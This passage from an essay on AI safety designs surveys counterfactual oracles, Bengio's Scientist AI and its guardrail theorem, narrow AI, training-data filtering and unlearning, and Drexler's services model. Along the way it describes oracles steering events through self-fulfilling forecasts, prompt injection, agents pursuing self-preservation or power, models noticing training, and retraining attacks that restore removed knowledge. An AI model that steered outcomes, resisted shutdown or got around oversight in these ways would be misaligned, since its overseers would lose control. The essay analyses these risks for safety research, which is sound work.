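One remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong proposed in 2017. A separate mechanism occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the designers score only the hidden answers. The oracle therefore learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used a causal diagram to explain why this works. The events that follow a published answer no longer affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them.

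Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that this oracle describes the wrong world, one where nobody reads the answer, although people who ask a question intend to read it. For a fire warning, the world without the warning is the right one to ask about. But if a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, her investors will also see the forecast, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. In Heitzig's example, a forecast of 10% or 90% would come true, and so would one of 80%, though only precariously.

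All three numbers would prove accurate once people heard them, so the oracle can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Its announcement will also affect what happens to the company. A system with a slight preference about the world could therefore act on it here without ever making a bad forecast. Anyone who wants a predictor without goals must do more than train it to be accurate.

### How the Scientist AI would learn

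In most early work on oracles, researchers assumed that a highly capable system already existed and studied how to contain it. The Scientist AI is an attempt to train one that never acquires preferences. In 2025, a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described it as a world model that generates theories to explain data, joined to an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support research on building more capable AI safely. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, and explained in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted an organisation that put safety ahead of commercial imperatives.

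*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplied formal definitions and a safety theorem, whereas the 2025 paper contained no equations. The design centres on the Predictor, which gives the probability that a statement is true. For example, given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the Predictor might return 0.05 (LawZero, *The Case for Scientist AI*). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that making such a system honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

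A language model learns to continue human text, including text in which people flatter, deceive or plead for their lives. The Scientist AI's developers would first sort all their training data into two kinds of record, a step they call contextualisation. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. In one example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. This record is true because the society did make the statement, but the Predictor should give a very low probability to the claim itself.

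The Predictor thus treats a plea for survival as evidence about the person who wrote it, rather than as text to imitate. Bengio and colleagues expect this to weaken prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an AI will read, because the Predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" only as something that somebody wrote.

Developers then train the Predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that results from starting with some initial beliefs and updating them on the data. A small case shows the calculation. Suppose a new fertiliser either works, so that 80% of treated plants thrive, or does nothing, so that 50% thrive. Both hypotheses are equally likely at first, and then three treated plants thrive. The probability that the fertiliser works is now

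0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.5³) ≈ 0.80,

and the probability that the next plant thrives is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5, or about 0.74. Once the initial beliefs and the data are fixed, there is only one correct answer, and it doesn't depend on what anybody would do with it.

The Predictor would compute a posterior over causal models of the whole world, giving higher initial probabilities to models with shorter descriptions. Nobody can carry out that calculation exactly, so developers would train a neural network on an objective whose only minimum is the posterior. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect more computing power to make the system both more accurate and safer, because it brings the network closer to the posterior. The posterior is honest only in the narrow sense that nobody has chosen its errors for their effects, and it can still be wrong if the data are poor.

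Outside mathematics and the sciences, most records would be communication acts, so the Predictor might learn what people tend to say but little about what is true. A second trained model, the Explainer, is meant to prevent this by proposing unobserved statements that could account for each record. If an author wrote that a compound relieves pain, the Explainer must include "the compound relieves pain" among its proposals. The Predictor gives that statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps explain the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the data better than habits of speech, because one fact about the compound could explain hundreds of articles and patients' reports.

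After training, the Explainer proposes several sets of relevant statements, the Predictor evaluates them, and the system averages the results. Users can read the statements as reasons for the answer. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes this arrangement as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.

### Training that ignores consequences

Honest data would not be enough to keep the Predictor free of goals if training rewarded it for steering events. LawZero compares the problem to a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then makes the prediction come true by throwing the match.

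The proposed solution is consequence-invariant training, in which the consequences of the Predictor's answers may not influence how developers train or select it. They would use a fixed dataset and could not choose between versions based on their performance after release. Later events could enter the data for a new Predictor, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, just as it learns to forecast the effects of a tax.

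Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time along a number line. If the Predictor forecasts a probability between 25% and 75% that the marker will move right, that forecast becomes the true probability. The Predictor could therefore steer the marker to 5 by forecasting that a move right is more likely whenever the marker is below 5, and that a move left is more likely whenever it is above. Each forecast would be accurate, so a test of accuracy would never reveal the steering.

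The condition is that swapping futures which were equally likely at the start must not change how the Predictor behaves. Here that means its pull at any position must mirror its pull at the opposite position. If it pulls right at 3, towards 5, it must pull left at −3, away from 5. A Predictor that meets the condition therefore cannot steer the marker to 5 from every starting point. It could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

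The protection therefore depends on the symmetries available, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many exist in realistic cases. They apply the condition to the training process rather than to every Predictor it produces, because a partly trained network will make lopsided errors. They concede that the condition is hard to test from the outside and that more work is needed to establish exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

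### Withholding an honest answer

A Predictor with no goals would answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one. The design therefore includes a guardrail, in which a scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a harmful event is if an answer is released and if it is withheld. The designers decide which events count as harmful.

Suppose they have listed the failure of a particular bank, and a user asks how likely the bank is to fail this month. If the system releases no prediction, the chance is 2%. If it publishes a forecast of 20%, some depositors will withdraw their money, raising the chance to 20%. The forecast would be accurate, but publishing it would have created most of the danger.

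The guardrail compares the two risks in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Here the rise is

ln(0.20 / 0.80) − ln(0.02 / 0.98) ≈ −1.39 + 3.89 = 2.5.

With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold the forecast, because the risk afterwards would exceed the limit of about 5.3%. Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters, because a rise in risk from one in a million to about 12 in a million also increases the log-odds by 2.5.

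Refusing to answer can also do harm. If the system usually answers questions about banks, depositors may be alarmed when it declines to discuss theirs. The Predictor can include that effect in the 2%, but Bengio and colleagues limit their analysis to settings where withholding an answer is the cautious choice.

A forecast of 2% might also come true once published, if it reassured depositors. When several forecasts would each be accurate, the scaffold chooses between them by written rules. A rule that prefers the forecast with the least predicted harm, for example, would have it publish 2%. This choice still steers events, but people can audit the rules.

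Heitzig would remove the choice. His oracle uses a rule fixed in advance to report a set of probabilities. It starts with the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result if people acted on any part of the set so far, and repeats this step until the set stops changing or, in harder cases, approaches a limit. In the bank example, the set contains only 2% if announcing 2% leaves the risk at 2%. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast would also include 20%.

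Heitzig's rule leaves no choice for a system with hidden preferences to exploit. But it requires estimates of how people would respond to many sets of numbers, and a wide set may not help them decide. The audited rule is easier to use but depends more on people choosing good criteria.

### The safety theorem

Neural-network training involves chance, and it might produce a Predictor that makes exactly the wrong mistakes. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, says that at every step of training

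probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group randomly initialised networks by loss, a measure of how far a network's answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share in any group. If at most one network in a billion were dangerous in any group, and training made such networks at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces one would be at most one in a million.

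The result is reassuring only if R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each user. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

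Bengio and colleagues offer that number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. That would be a poor assumption, because a single bias, such as underestimating harm that builds up slowly, could produce all 10,000 errors. They acknowledge that dangerous networks may not be rare if the errors that matter for safety hardly affect the loss.

They argue that C is small because training never measures consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Features that help a network fit the data would have to coincide with features that make it dangerous. This could conceivably happen if, for example, a network learned common patterns first and underrated rare harms for much of its training.

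Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could search for dangerous networks at a given level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is true. Random networks are almost never accurate enough to resemble a useful Predictor.

A simpler result does not require C to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and it is then as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But a guardrail that checks answers one by one can miss harm that accumulates. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.9, each would stay below a threshold of 1, but if the rises added up, they would increase a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that the whole sequence of answers stays within the limit.

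### What is missing from the design

The largest practical gap is in the first step, sorting the data. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but provide no program that does it. Software would have to recognize that a thermometer reading in a hospital's records is a measurement but the same number in a newspaper is a claim about one, and make distinctions like this correctly across an enormous body of text. The researchers expect occasional errors and would handle them with data checks and more cautious answers.

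The Predictor must also extend the factual way of writing to subjects in which it has seen few verified facts. If it failed, its probability for "the minister lied" might reflect how likely a confident writer would be to say so, rather than how likely it is to be true, and the Predictor would be imitating people again. Bengio and colleagues assume that it can succeed, and propose testing this assumption by comparing a system's answers to factual statements with its answers to the same claims attributed to speakers, and by checking that paraphrases and translations receive consistent probabilities.

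A network might also contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps by putting reasons into sentences that people can question. But Bengio and colleagues say this solves only part of the problem, because a network's internal calculations may not correspond to any sentence.

The theorem covers danger that arises within the Predictor. It doesn't cover people misusing honest answers, harmful mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or someone manipulating the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm. Danger is judged by the posterior's own probabilities, so a hazard that the data don't reveal wouldn't count against a Predictor.

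### Evidence and outside criticism

The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves validation to future work. LawZero has published experiments on existing language models, including a study of whether they can recognise dropout (the random switching-off of parts of a network) and random noise added to their internal signals. The title of the resulting paper states that they can. Developers have used dropout during training, so a model that detects it might be able to tell when it is being trained. This is evidence about how today's models could behave differently under training, but it doesn't test whether the Scientist AI would work.

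*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examined which of seven general problems could defeat the earlier version of the design and each of six other safety techniques. It found the Scientist AI and one other technique vulnerable to the fewest problems. The Scientist AI's clearest weakness was that systems trained this way would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt developers to use something else.

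Dung and Mai were less sure about very capable systems. They thought agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, however it was trained, and that even without agency, a superintelligent chatbot might manipulate people into giving it more tools. The 2026 paper answers both worries by arguing that training gives the Predictor no incentive to steer anyone, but this argument depends on the same untested assumptions as the theorem.

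Dung and Mai were probably too generous in judging that the Scientist AI wouldn't suffer from dangerous generalisation. Their reason was that it doesn't rely on training a system to behave well. But they marked down another technique because neural networks can generalise in unexpected ways. The Predictor is also a neural network, and it has to apply what it learned from verified facts to very different questions.

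### A Predictor inside an agent

Even a Predictor that met every condition could become part of an agent, as the chatbot did when its user pasted every answer into a command line. A short program could list 50 possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a user's goal, carry out the best one and repeat the process.

Such an agent would have the readable goal that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini valued in language agents, and a guardrail could check each action before the program took it. But the pressure towards self-preservation would remain. If staying switched on made success more likely, an honest Predictor would give plans that prevented a shutdown a higher probability of success, and the program would choose one of them unless the guardrail or another rule excluded it.

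The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* stated in July 2026 that the organization was already researching how to extend the design to agents.

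## Making systems narrow, and what that costs

The Scientist AI would have wide knowledge but no goals. Developers could instead let a system have goals and limit what it knows how to do, though it might still act without supervision. For example, a robotic laboratory could test drug candidates all night but couldn't persuade a stranger to send it money. Limits on breadth are therefore separate from limits on autonomy, and they have different drawbacks.

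### What a specialist would lack

The safety argument for narrow systems is that they would lack the skills to stay out of human control for long. To do that, an AI system would have to notice that someone meant to switch it off, break into other computers or persuade somebody to help, pay for the machines it ran on, and change its plans as people responded. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) write in *On the creation of narrow AI* that operating autonomously in the world requires a large breadth of skills. The argument also assumes that a system can be superhuman in one field without having these skills, which chess programs show is possible, and that it can't acquire them later. If all of this holds, a narrow system with a bad goal can't do much to achieve it.

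Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told a conference in Seoul in September 2026 that a narrow system usually fails within a limited task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways (Viet Nam News, *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks*, 2026). This makes a narrow system easier to test. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to their being built with bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs.

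Making a system narrow limits the harm from its mistakes less than it might seem, because a failure can stay within one field and still hurt many people. The programs that contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010 could do nothing but trade. Whether a narrow system lacks the skills to escape depends on its field. A system specialized in hacking or persuasion has some of those skills, and one specialized in programming isn't far from being able to hack. Narrowness also doesn't prevent misuse, since an excellent biology tool could help someone make a pathogen.

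In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues think people might safely operate narrow agents whose limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They would also confine each agent's actions to its own field, so that a driving system could only drive. But they warn that several narrow agents might collude.

How a narrow system learned its skill also matters. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which many narrow systems pick up a desire to survive because they learned by imitating people, though most people believe such systems have no drives of their own. The story illustrates a difference between a system trained only on protein structures and one that learned a single job from human writing, but it isn't evidence that narrow systems would develop such a desire.

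### Specialists trained from scratch

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is the standard example of the first kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind began the project in 2018 and trained the model on amino acid sequences and structures laboratories had already worked out. In 2020 the second version dominated CASP, a blind test in which programs predict structures that researchers have determined but not yet released. A prediction takes minutes or hours and can give researchers a starting point that might otherwise have taken months or years. AlphaFold has made more than 200 million predictions, and two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

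John Moult, who co-founded CASP, says in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* that DeepMind chose the problem because the company could show clearly whether it had succeeded. That is much of the reason the approach worked. Biologists had spent decades collecting correct answers, and the blind test gave a score that nobody could dispute. In other fields, a simulator can replace the collected answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, which let AlphaGo generate its own practice games and become better than any person.

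Most tasks have neither a collection of correct answers nor an exact simulator to train a narrow system on. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* recommends that agencies use a narrow tool wherever a viable one exists, but predicts that in many cases none will. The training data may be missing, the task may be too new, or development may cost too much.

Even with plenty of data from the right field, training may fail because getting closer to the solution doesn't improve the network's results. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial puzzle. A network receives 64 bits, each a one or a zero, and must determine whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits is odd or even, without being given which 16 matter. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose them, and a guess that includes only 15 of the right bits does no better than chance. Of 40 networks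 trained only on this puzzle, none had learned it after two billion examples.

The researchers then mixed in four easier puzzles, each with the same question about a different four of the 16 bits. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64. This time 27 of 40 networks learned the hard puzzle, usually within 200 million examples. These networks probably solved the easier puzzles first and then combined the answers.

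A narrow skill may therefore depend on simpler skills that appear only in broader data. If so, a model trained only on legal contracts might read contracts worse than one also trained on novels and arithmetic. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars learn to drive without training on internet text. Nobody knows how many valuable skills resemble the puzzle rather than driving. But when they wrote in 2025, the best systems for mathematics and programming could also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking.

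### Leaving out one dangerous subject

A less drastic approach is to train a general model on data that leaves out one subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

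The filter first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, passed them to a small classifier that could distinguish a paper on enhancing viruses from an ordinary biology text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

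The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the forbidden knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training, which is the main worry with open-weight models because anyone can download them and continue to train them. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing material over 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of it. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training.

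In absolute terms this isn't much protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands. They expect that attackers would have more trouble getting good training data. The dataset they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, and a dataset of truly dangerous information might be even harder to assemble.

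The knowledge can also return without any training. When the researchers gave a filtered model a paper's abstract and asked a question the abstract answered, it did well. An agent with a search engine could fill the gap in the same way, at least for easily found information. So limiting what a model knows depends partly on limiting what it can look up. A company that runs the model on its own computers could use this by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

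A more serious difficulty for the argument about escape is that filtering seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't need precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer could probably keep a model ignorant of particular software flaws. Persuasion would be much harder to remove, because people try to persuade each other in novels, advertisements, court judgments and family emails, and a model that had seen none of these would hardly know how people use language.

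The experiment is also small by current standards. Its models weren't competitive even with others of their size, and it tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are a poor substitute for watching someone try to use a model in a laboratory.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would prefer to remove knowledge of a subject from a model they already have, which researchers call unlearning. One of the better methods, circuit breaking, adds a round of training that scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes text on that subject and preserves them for everything else.

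Before any tampering, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, and it was better at preventing a model from using an abstract that contained the answer. But the protection quickly wore off when the researchers continued to train the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, although nobody was trying to remove it. The filtered models were unaffected. Circuit breaking probably wore off because late training usually changes a model's behavior only superficially and leaves the underlying abilities in place, an explanation O'Brien and colleagues take from earlier research. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best results overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the relevant text.

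Even cutting out parts of a network does not always remove a skill permanently. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of puzzles, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first family. They deleted as many as they could while still being able to restore the first skill with a little retraining. That retraining often brought back some of the second skill too, because the two skills shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied between networks, depending on the random numbers used at the start of training. In these small networks, an extra round of training that pushed the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero stopped the second skill from returning.

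Skills may be harder to separate in language models. The same researchers cut down a small version of Meta's Llama to specialise it in the programming language Python. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model's knowledge of Python isn't stored in any particular place, and so can't be isolated by choosing which parts to delete. The researchers didn't test whether the smaller model had lost its other abilities, which is the most important question for safety.

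### Copying one skill from a general model

Bengio and colleagues mention another way to make a narrow model, which is to distill it from a general one. In distillation, a new network learns to reproduce the general model's outputs on one kind of task. The new network starts untrained, so it should learn only what those outputs contain. O'Brien and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which distillation on filtered data made the removal of an ability more robust to attacks, though the models had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks ran for at most 500 steps.

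This cleaner method is more expensive. When Michaud and colleagues compared ways of making a Python specialist of a given size, distilling a new model took much more data than pruning an existing one and retraining it. A developer who wants a cheap specialist will therefore be tempted to prune, which is more likely to leave other abilities in the model.

Both methods also require building the general model first. A company could then protect its customers from a general agent by selling only specialists. But the general model would still be running on the company's own computers, and the attack on Hugging Face started inside a developer's own research systems.

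Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or whether its ability comes mostly from a single method of thinking that it applies to everything. The answer affects every way of making a narrow system from a general one. If the skills are separate, a developer should be able to take out the useful ones and leave the rest, but if the model relies mostly on a single method, a narrow version may never be as good as the original. Their experiments offer some support for each view, and the answer may differ between folding proteins and running a business.

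### General models in a specialist's field

Protein science has been the strongest case for narrow AI, so it is a good place to measure what is lost by making systems narrow. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general models can now do much of the design work that used to need specialist ones.

In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code to design small proteins that would bind to them. A specialist model called SolubleMPNN then chose an amino acid sequence for each shape, and other specialist models helped pick which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 18 of the 35 bound to a single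 target and only one bound to the hardest. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialist design model, reported higher success rates, but these rates depend on how strictly researchers screen candidates before testing and what they count as binding.

GPT-6.2 also chose sequences itself in other experiments. It redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound. This task was easier because the original antibodies already worked.

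OpenAI's computer tests compare the two kinds of model more directly. The figures below come from Infobae and from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

| Task | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
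| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | About 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a whole protein's shape from its sequence, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.38 (unreleased OpenAI model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general models lead in the first three rows, but the specialist models RFdiffusion and DiffDock-L date from 2023 and 2024. A new specialist might well regain the lead if a company spent as much on it as OpenAI spends on its general models. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed which biological data its models trained on, so some of their success could be memorization. Memorization can't explain all of it, because many of the sequences that worked were very different from the originals.

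The last row is the problem AlphaFold was built to solve, and there the specialist is far ahead. Biologists usually take a score above 0.5 to mean that a prediction has the right overall fold, so the general model typically gets even the overall fold wrong. But HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reports that scores rose from 0.16 to 0.26 to 0.38 across successive OpenAI models. At that rate, a general model would need about five more steps to match ESMFold2, and OpenAI now releases models every few months.

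Opinions differ on how long specialist models will keep their advantage. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* describes a test by Xinming Tu, a researcher at Phylo, in which Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialist models trained on large collections of sequences. But Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, said that key stages still need specialist systems. Martin Pačesa, who studies protein structures at the University of Zurich, thinks specialist models will stay ahead at most single tasks, according to a news report on OpenAI's results.

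General models are also easier to adapt, which accuracy scores don't measure. Each specialist model accepts only certain kinds of input, and adapting one to a new requirement can mean rewriting its software or retraining it. With GPT-6.2, a scientist can type the new requirement in a sentence. For a laboratory without its own programmers, this may matter more than a few percentage points of accuracy.

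DeepMind has also moved toward general models. In 2026 it dissolved the AlphaFold team, and The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that members moved to other projects, including some built around Gemini, the company's general model. Pushmeet Kohli, who heads DeepMind's AI for Science team, said that the company had spent nine years pursuing grand challenges with concrete goals but that "the strategy has evolved" (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*). Moult and other scientists told Scientific American that the team had largely finished its job, which weakens this as evidence against specialized systems. Some members also moved to other specific problems, such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion, and biologists still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work.

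### Yampolskiy's case and the reply to it

Yampolskiy wants developers to stop at narrow tools. He thinks such tools, such as those for protein folding, could provide much of the money and knowledge that people hope to get from AI. He would regulate them as lightly as possible where they harm nobody except perhaps the person who chose to use them. Makers of more powerful systems would have to prove that their products are safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He believes no such proof is possible for superintelligence, so in practice he supports banning it. He has compared permanent control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", a comparison that appears among his premises in *Why They Disagree* (2025).

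His argument combines two limits, one on autonomy and one on breadth. He says the main problem begins when AI turns from a tool under a person's control into an agent that acts on its own, but his remedy is mostly to limit breadth. A narrow agent meets only the limit on breadth, and a general chatbot meets only the limit on autonomy. He would probably want both limits for the most capable systems, and the case for each limit would then need its own evidence.

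The protein results are evidence that general models are catching up with specialists at design, but not yet at structure prediction. Where general models do catch up, people who insist on specialists could end up with worse tools, but this is mainly a commercial objection. If a general model and a specialist do a job equally well, a society worried about loss of control can use the specialist and lose only some convenience. Safety and usefulness would truly conflict only if general models were much better than any specialist people could build.

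General agents are probably much better at work that crosses many fields. Yampolskiy complains that companies are trying to build a "drop-in employee" that could do many kinds of work. No collection of correct answers exists for that job. A system that could do it would need to write, plan, negotiate and use a computer, the same skills that proponents of narrow tools want to withhold for safety. A policy of narrow tools would give up most of this product. Yampolskiy accepts that loss but doesn't estimate its size, and his claim that narrow tools would keep much of the financial benefit is hard to check. AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, though partly because DeepMind gave it away.

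How much is lost by making a system narrow therefore depends on the field. Little is lost on problems with good data and a clear score, which include some of the most valuable in science and medicine, but a lot is lost in office work, where companies expect to earn much of their money from agents. The two kinds of system can also be combined. In OpenAI's main experiment, a general model designed the shapes and specialists did the rest. Better specialists would make that combination more capable too.

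## General ability assembled from many limited services

The division of labour in OpenAI's protein experiment might also work for much larger jobs. No narrow system can replace an office worker on its own, but a big enough collection might. People could then have general ability without building a general agent.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) under the name Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is an AI system that performs one kind of task with limited time and resources, such as translating a book or checking a circuit design. A collection of services becomes comprehensive because some services develop others. If a town wants to predict which of its water pipes will burst, one service asks officials what they need, others gather data and train a model, and another tests it. The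 finished model only predicts bursts, but the collection as a whole has general ability because it can develop the services it lacks.

### Automating AI research without a self-improving agent

Drexler was responding to the fear that an AI agent would rewrite its own software, get better at rewriting it, and soon become far more capable than people. He agreed that AI could speed up AI research enormously. As AI advances, people will be able to automate more human tasks, including those that make up AI research. But Drexler expected the improvement to happen across many systems. A service that discovers a better training method need not apply it to itself, because developers can use the method to build the next set of services, one of which may find a still better method. By 2017, programs were already searching for better neural-network designs, although people had to define which designs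 to search through.

Such research might become too fast for people to take part in every step. Drexler therefore separates participation, which can cause delays, from guidance and monitoring, which don't have to. People guide research by setting its objectives and judging its results, and they monitor it by watching for signs of danger. He thought basic research could safely run at full speed in this way, because a better algorithm need not directly affect the world until somebody builds an application with it.

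The Hugging Face intrusion, which began inside OpenAI's research systems, is a counterexample to that last step. Developers have to run capable agents to study them, so a research system can affect the outside world long before anyone turns its results into a product.

### Limited tasks and limited goals

Two of Drexler's claims explain why he expected services to be safer than a general agent. The first is that the ability to learn differs from competence. Even a perfect learning algorithm can't fly a plane if it is trained only on court judgments, because it also needs the right data, time and computing power. Developers can separate the two by using a learning algorithm to produce a system that no longer learns. They can produce agents, such as self-driving cars, in the same way. The second claim is that agents are one kind of product the collection of services can supply, and that the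 development process doesn't need an agent to run it.

The second claim is that a system with a limited task can have equally limited goals. A translation service might have more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any scholar, since all of these help with difficult sentences, and still have no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Staying switched on or gaining money wouldn't improve the translation, and training for speed would discourage spending time on such plans. Drexler's services are therefore narrow in their tasks but not necessarily in their knowledge, which is what developers try to narrow when they filter biology out of training data.

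A task can sound small and still have no limit on the time or resources it could take. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a program trying to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. So besides giving a service a narrow task, developers must limit how long it works and what resources it may use.

The agents in the Hugging Face case also had limited tasks, so Drexler's reasoning doesn't rule out agents briefly seeking power when a task is very hard or impossible without it.

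### Designing a bridge

Drexler uses engineering design to show how people and services would work together. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he divides any large project into proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing plans, and has people do the choosing. If a town needed a bridge, the work might go as follows.

| Step | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the job | One service discusses the town's needs with officials, and another turns the answers into loads, clearances and a cost limit | Whether the specification describes what they want |
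| Proposing | Several competing services produce designs | Whether to ask for other kinds of bridge |
| Criticising | Separate services look for weak joints, flood damage and hidden costs | Which objections need an answer |
| Testing | Simulators apply traffic, wind and floods to each design | How much risk is acceptable |
| Approving | An advisory service lists the remaining designs with their costs, benefits and risks | Which design to build, if any |
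| Building | Specialist agents order materials and schedule work, while others track safety and spending | Whether to continue, change the plan or stop |

The designers compete to produce good designs, and the critics succeed by finding faults in those designs. None of these services has the task of getting a bridge built by any available means. Drexler also argues that human involvement improves the product here, because designing something for people includes finding out what they want.

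The advisory service needs the most care. Armstrong and Yudkowsky had warned that a program that chooses its words for their effects may manipulate its users. Drexler proposes scoring advice by how well things would go if the client followed it, regardless of how likely the client is to follow it. Suppose one bridge design would be worth $10 million to the town, and a fair description gives it a 50% chance of approval, for an expected value of $5 million. A flattering description raises the chance to 90% and the expected value to $9 million, so a service scored on expected value should flatter the design. If the developers instead score the service on the value of the bridge once built, both descriptions score $10 million, so flattery doesn't raise the score.

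This removes one reason to manipulate people, but competition can create another. Drexler concedes that if companies compete on how popular their advice is, the most persuasive systems may win even when their advice is bad. The score also depends on estimates of how well unbuilt bridges would perform, so errors in the simulators will affect the advice.

### Would one integrated agent do better?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on CAIS* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

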